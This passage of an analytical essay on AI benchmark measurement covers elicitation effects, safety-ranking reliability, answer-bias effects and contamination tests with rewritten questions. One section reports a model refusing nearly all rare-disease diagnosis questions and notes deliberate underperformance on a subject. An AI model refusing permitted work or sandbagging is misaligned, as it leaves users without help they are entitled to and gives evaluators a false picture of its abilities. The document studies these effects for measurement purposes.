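The ratio of the BBQ score to the TruthfulQA score is 1.19 in multiple choice and 1.17 in open-ended form, so the effect of the format almost cancels. The difference in log-odds more than doubles, from 1.46 to 3.09. But the ratio doesn't cancel the effect for sycophancy and MMLU. With the same models, sycophancy divided by MMLU rises from 0.39 to 0.70.

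The experiment also included a scaffold that made three calls with the full question and a fourth to combine the answers. In multiple choice, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right with or without it. In open-ended form, they got 843 right without it and 837 with it. Making several calls can therefore leave the overall score almost unchanged, while changing the format moves some benchmarks by up to 20 points. But this scaffold never split the question, so the result doesn't show that map-reduce does harm only by losing the answer options.

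Part of the format effect may come from grading. A program graded the multiple-choice answers by matching letters, while a language model graded the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient on some benchmarks than on others. A few MMLU questions also referred to options that the open-ended version didn't show. Leaving out these questions reduced the gap in the direct set-up from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

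Comparing two models on one benchmark worked best in the agent data, but here elicitation can still change the gap between them. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trails it by 60.0% to 75.0% in open-ended form. On the full sycophancy benchmark, Opus leads Llama 4 by 49.0% to 11.0% in the direct set-up but only by 32.2% to 29.8% in map-reduce.

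One possible reason is that splitting the question can remove both the answer options and the pressure to agree with the user. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's, and both models agreed with the user more often when the sub-questions mentioned them. This is only a correlation, since Gringras didn't control what the sub-questions contained.

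### Whether the models have an overall ranking

Gringras also asked whether the models' average safety scores would rank them similarly on other benchmarks and in other set-ups. He used variance components, as Hardy and colleagues did, to calculate a generalizability coefficient, G, which measures the reliability of those averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark makes up 58.8% of the random variance, so the models' ranking depends a lot on the benchmark.

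The interval is so wide that the ranking could be anything from worthless to quite reliable, so the result can't support a claim that one of these models is safer overall or a claim that overall rankings are meaningless. The analysis covers only four benchmarks and five models, because Gemini had no valid sycophancy results. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, while putting the faulty records back lowers it to 0. Gringras projects that even 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise G only to 0.51.

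Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that does unusually badly in that format would add to the interaction even if it had no particular weakness in the behaviour being tested. A large interaction therefore doesn't by itself justify subtracting one benchmark score from another to measure a model's relative strengths.

### When the factor depends on the correct answer

The factor can vary even between questions in one benchmark. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, the model BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No", while another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse.

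A model that always answers "Yes" would score 48.8% on Web of Lies and 42.0% on BBH's Navigation task, where "Yes" is correct for 105 of the 250 questions. The ratio of the first score to the second is 1.16. For a model that always answers "No", the ratio would be 0.88. Both ratios depend only on the share of questions in each task whose correct answer is "Yes".

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gains or loses depending on which answer is correct. They added this answer effect to a version of item response theory that also allows for other interactions between models and questions. Two models, a variant of Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answered almost the same number of questions correctly (3,253 and 3,239), but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. Excluding the answer effect while holding all other estimates fixed moved Phi from 396th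 place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

These are extreme cases, since the median move was 61 places. The size of the moves depends on the statistical model. When Luo and colleagues let the answer effect differ between tasks, the median move was 22 places. In that model, Phi ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th without the effect.

The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed that reading a model's word probabilities directly can reveal knowledge that the model seems to lack when asked a question. In a smaller test on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to option labels, such as A or B, with those they gave to the text of the options. The two methods ranked 17 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing the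 estimated label effect reduced the correlation to 0.88, so the adjustment didn't recover the ranking from the other format.

### Refusal on one subject

The elicitation factor also becomes task-specific when a model refuses questions on one subject or deliberately underperforms on it. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the effect of refusals by counting them separately from wrong answers.

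Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, and 20.0% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. It scored 79.7% on MedQA and 65.0% on PubMedQA with refusals counted as wrong, and 96.6% and 81.3% on the questions it answered. Because the refusal rates are similar, the ratio of the MedQA score to the PubMedQA score is about the same under both scoring methods, 1.23 and 1.19. But on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the questions, and its first diagnosis was right in only 0.36% of all cases. With refusals counted as wrong, its MedQA score is about 220 times its RareBench score, compared with 3.5 times for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused almost nothing on either test.

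Leaving out the refused questions is only a partial correction, because they may differ from the rest. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered.

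## Rewritten test questions: subtraction that removes too much

Testers who suspect contamination can subtract a model's score on rewritten questions from its score on the public originals. This should cancel the effects of both capability and the scaffold, leaving only the benefit of having seen the questions.

In one problem from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. A rewritten version might have Amira send a three-page report to each of two clients twice a week. Both answers are 624. If a model does better on the public problems than on the rewritten ones, the public problems may have been in its training data.

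### New questions in an old style

The best-known comparison of this kind used new problems instead of rewritten ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K and kept the set, GSM1k, private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none.

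The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also timed 14 people, who solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k in 15 minutes. With so few people, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could still have been somewhat harder.

Later work has made such gaps harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that either memorization or imperfect matching would explain the drop on GSM1k. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' logical errors on GSM8K and on slightly altered versions of its problems. The error rate on the altered versions was 6 points higher for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point higher for GPT-4o, but 2 points lower for Phi-3 Mini. Contamination shouldn't make a model worse at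 the original questions, so something else, possibly the wording, can evidently produce a gap of a few points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can raise or lower results and can look like contamination.

### Matched forms and private control questions

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, try to bound how much of the gap comes from rewording alone. They rewrite each public question in two ways, keeping its numbers, facts and answer. The gap for one question is the model's result on the public wording (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its average result on the two rewrites. If the model solves the James problem and only one of its rewrites, the gap is 0.5. Δ is the average gap over all the questions.

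The effect of elicitation seems to cancel in Δ. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% on the public wording and 71.5% on the rewrites when a 320-token limit cut off about 30% of its answers. With a 768-token limit and a program that recognized more answer formats, it scored 93.0% and 93.8%. Both scores rose by about 22 points, but the gap moved only from −0.5 to −0.8 points. This is weak evidence because the gap was near zero to begin with, as with Haiku's nearly equal scores on GAIA.

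A gap isn't proof of contamination, since the rewrites may be a little harder than the originals. Opoku and Banahene therefore write

Δ = τ + b

Here τ is the part of the gap that comes from exposure to the public question. The form mismatch, b, is the gap the same model would show if it had never seen the question. There are more unknowns than measurements, as with the pyrometer.

They estimate b with a negative control, a comparison in which the effect of interest can't occur, so any difference must have another cause. They wrote 60 arithmetic problems that had never been public, each with a first version in the style of GSM8K and two rewrites. Exposure can't cause the gap on these control questions, b_C. The method resembles calibrating an emissivity ratio at a known temperature and then using it elsewhere.

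But the control questions may not behave exactly like GSM8K, so Opoku and Banahene assume that b and b_C differ by at most ρ. They use 2 points as their main value of ρ and also report results for values from 0 to 10.

The bound on τ follows directly. Suppose Δ lies between L and U, and b_C lies between L_C and U_C. Then b lies between L_C − ρ and U_C + ρ. Since τ = Δ − b, it is smallest when Δ is as small as possible and b is as large as possible, and it is largest in the opposite case:

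L − U_C − ρ ≤ τ ≤ U − L_C + ρ

If each of the two measured intervals has a 2.5% chance of missing the true value and ρ is large enough, the final interval misses at most 5% of the time.

Phi-3-mini scored 82.0% on 200 public GSM8K questions and 80.3% on their rewrites. The gap is 1.8 points before rounding, with a 97.5% interval of about ±4.0. On the control questions, its gap is 0.8 points, ±5.6. Subtracting the control gap from the first gap gives 1.0 for τ, and the uncertainties add to 4.0 + 5.6 + 2.0 = 11.6. The exposure effect could therefore be anywhere from −10.6 to +12.6 points.

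Nearly half of that uncertainty comes from the small number of control questions. With 200 control questions instead of 60, the total uncertainty would fall from 11.6 to about 9.1, if their gaps varied as much as those of the original 60.

Opoku and Banahene tested five models on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found no clear effect of exposure in any of them. But their rule would rarely have detected one, because it required the intervals for both Δ and τ to exclude zero. In simulations with a ten-point advantage on the public wording, the rule detected the advantage in only 5% of cases on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, while the interval for Δ alone excluded zero in at least 96% of cases.

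### Leaking the questions on purpose

Opoku and Banahene then deliberately contaminated four small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, by training each on the public wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions, mixed with other material. They repeated the training with four random seeds per model. The rewrites never appeared in the training data.

Such training can damage a model's general arithmetic, so they compared the leaked questions with the 100 they had held back. In the first run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the leaked wording rose from 46% to 61%, while accuracy on the public wording of the other questions fell from 49% to 40%. Leaking therefore gave a benefit of 15 + 9 = 24 points. On rewrites, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for the leaked questions and fell by 9 for the others, so the benefit was 17.5 points.

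The table gives the average benefit over the four runs of each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

Leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had not seen. Subtraction therefore leaves only 6 points of the leak's effect. For StableLM the result is negative, even though the leak raised its accuracy by 18 points.

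The reason is that exposure has two effects. Some of the benefit, v, depends on the exact wording, and some, h, comes from having learned the question itself. If a model without exposure would score c on either version, and the forms are equally hard, then

public score − rewritten score = (c + h + v) − (c + h) = v

The subtraction cancels h along with capability, much as subtracting one benchmark from another cancels general capability. The control questions correct only for form mismatch, so they don't help. Even a perfectly accurate interval for τ describes only v.

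The hidden share is 19.2/25.2, or 76%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the benefit was larger on the rewrites than on the leaked wording. Before rounding, the lower limit is just under half, so Opoku and Banahene call the hidden share "substantial" and don't claim it is most of the effect. Adding more seeds didn't narrow the interval, because every run used the same 200 questions.

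The share also varies widely between models; it is 32% for SmolLM2 and 118% for StableLM. OLMo is a special case because its accuracy on the held-back questions fell by 34 points in the first run. Much of its measured benefit therefore came from not forgetting the leaked questions. Without OLMo, the average share would still be 74%.

More of the gain from leaked questions shows up in the difference between public and rewritten scores when the answer options are reworded too. On ARC, Opoku and Banahene first reworded only the questions. Leaking the questions with their correct answers raised the score by about 48 points on the public wording and 51 on these rewrites, so the difference did not show the gain. A model that has memorized the text of the right option can recognize it in either version. When they also reworded the options, the gain on the rewrites fell to about 20 points, which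 would leave roughly 28 points in the difference. These figures come from one model, which answered nearly every leaked question correctly, so the maximum possible score may have limited its gain on the public wording.

The same training with no leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so the training procedure itself probably didn't cause these effects.

### Why finding no gap proves little

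Suppose a tester can show that the visible gap is at most 5 points. If half of the benefit carries over to the rewrites, the total could be as high as 10 points. If 76% carries over, it could be as high as 21, and if all of it does, the visible gap puts no limit on the total. Nobody knows which figure applies to a large model whose training data included a question once among trillions of words. The experiment used small models and repeated the leaked questions three times in a small training set.

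Writing new questions may not solve the problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded benchmark questions with the same meaning. Scores also rose on questions from the same benchmark that had no such duplicate in the training data. In one author's copy of the paper, *soft contamination*, the gains in the more realistic experiments are 18 to 22 points on the benchmark and 13 to 19 on the held-out questions. Subtracting the held-out gain from the benchmark gain would hide more than half of the benchmark gain.

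The more closely the new questions in a set like GSM1k resemble the old ones, the better the two sets match in difficulty, but the more likely it is that contamination with the old questions also raises scores on the new ones.

Zhang and colleagues considered a similar possibility when the leading models showed no gap: those models might have seen GSM8K and still have learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems. In that case their scores may be inflated very little, because a model that can solve the problems anyway doesn't gain much from having seen them. A gap of zero doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the benefit of having seen the problems carries over to the new ones.

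The original score minus the rewritten score can be negative even when models were certainly trained on the original questions. According to *Section 6*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, most question-and-answer pairs from the chart-reading benchmark CharXiv were in the training data, yet all the models scored higher on rewritten versions. Memorization may have had little effect, but the models would also score higher if the rewritten questions were easier.

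Averages can also hide errors. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, studied methods that try to suppress memorized answers during a test. Researchers usually judge these methods by how close the average score comes to that of an uncontaminated model. If half the questions score 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the average gap is zero even though the score on every question is wrong. Hou and colleagues instead compare the models question by question. This requires an uncontaminated version of the model, which outside testers rarely have.

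### A baseline that contains only the nuisance

Division worked better in a study of agents that received the same task in different languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested whether an agent takes the same steps in Hindi as in English. The study scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the sequences of tools it called agreed. If the agent translates, searches and finishes in one language but only searches and finishes in the other, two steps match, and the agreement is 2 × 2/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

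An agent may not repeat its own steps even when a task is repeated in the same language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran every task twice and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between repeat runs in the same language. They call this ratio retention. These are the figures at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.

| Model | Between languages | Repeat runs | Retention |
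|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.675 | 0.906 | 0.728 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.618 | 0.863 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.490 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.642 | 0.901 | 0.709 |

(Retention pools the data in a slightly different way, so it isn't exactly the quotient of the other two columns.)

Qwen3 has the lowest self-agreement of the four models, which makes it appear the most affected by a change of language. The range of agreement between languages across the models is 31% of the mean, and dividing by self-agreement cuts this to 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, where the agents behave more randomly, the division cuts it only from 29% to 16%.

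Mukherjee and colleagues also list a fall in the spread from 81% to 34% beside this correction. Both figures describe the undivided gap between the two kinds of agreement, 81% at temperature 0.5 and 34% at temperature 0, so the division didn't cause the fall.

A ratio that had lost all its information would be the same for every model, so a small spread doesn't prove success. But retention still varies from 0.61 to 0.82 across combinations of model and benchmark, and a smaller Gemma model has a retention of only 0.63.

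This baseline is useful because the repeat runs include the agent's randomness but no change of language, so dividing by them doesn't cancel the effect of language. A rewritten question is a worse baseline for contamination because exposure may have helped the model on the rewritten question too.

Chance agreement adds to both scores, so dividing one by the other doesn't remove it. With only five tools, two sequences for unrelated tasks have an average agreement of about 0.56. When Mukherjee and colleagues corrected both scores for chance before dividing, retention fell from 71–73% to 15–18%. The models were still about 3 points apart, but because the average was lower, that gap grew from about 4% of the average to about 19%. Much of the models' apparent similarity therefore came from the chance agreement they shared.

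The division also does not remove the effect of length. Retention changed by 6 points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen3 depending on whether the agents were told to take at most two steps, at least five or at least eight. These changes are more than twice the range in retention across the four models.

### Control tasks for an elicitation mismatch

A tester could correct a ratio of two benchmark scores by using control tasks and an explicit bound. The unknown is m = ln(e₁/e₂), the mismatch between the elicitation factors. The same model would attempt control tasks from both benchmarks in the original scaffold and in a much stronger one. Comparing its results in the two scaffolds gives an estimate of m, called m_C, and the tester assumes that m and m_C differ by at most ρ. If ln(s₁/s₂) lies between L and U, and m_C lies between L_C and U_C, then the corrected log ratio lies between L − U_C − ρ and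 U − L_C + ρ.

In the earlier example, two logistic benchmarks have difficulties of 2 and 0, the model has θ = 1, and a scaffold loses 10% of successes on the harder benchmark only. The plain ratio gives an estimate of 0.77 for θ. With 500 tasks per benchmark, the 95% interval is 0.40 to 1.13, assuming the mismatch is exactly zero.

Suppose the tester has 60 control tasks from the harder benchmark that the model always solves in the strong scaffold, the model solves 54 of them in the scaffold under test, and the easier benchmark is known to lose nothing. The control tasks give m_C = ln(0.9), or −0.105, with a 97.5% interval of about ±0.10. If ρ is 0.05, the estimate moves to the correct value of 1, but its interval widens to 0.25 to 1.75. With tests of this size, correcting a 10% mismatch loses more precision than it gains in accuracy. The correction would be more useful for a large mismatch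 or with far more tasks.

The bound is also hard to choose. In Starace's GAIA results, moving from ReAct to PAR multiplied the ratio of Level 2 to Level 1 scores by 1.54 for Opus and by 0.98 for GPT-5.5. A tester who used GPT-5.5's results to correct Opus's would have needed a ρ of at least 0.45. In the example above, a ρ of 0.45 would widen the interval to about −1 to 3. The control data therefore have to come from the model under test.

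The control questions also have to come from similar tasks, with the same answer format and about the same number of steps. Opoku and Banahene found that their control gap depended on how they read the model's answers. On the ARC control questions, SmolLM2 scored 8.8 points lower on the public-style wording when they measured the probability of each option's text, and 8.8 points higher when the model wrote a letter.

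To set ρ from evidence, testers would need to have measured the mismatch on both control tasks and ordinary tasks for several pairs of benchmarks. Guessing too low can produce intervals that often miss the right answer. In a simulation by Opoku and Banahene with a true difference of 5 points, intervals that assumed no difference contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time, while intervals with ρ set to 5 points almost always contained it.

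Control tasks are useful mainly when the strong scaffold is too expensive to run on the whole test, since otherwise the tester could report the strong scaffold's scores. They also measure only how much worse the ordinary scaffold does than the strong one. If both scaffolds lack a tool that the harder benchmark requires, both fail the same tasks they would have passed with it, and the comparison cancels that loss just as a paraphrase cancels the benefit of having learned a question.
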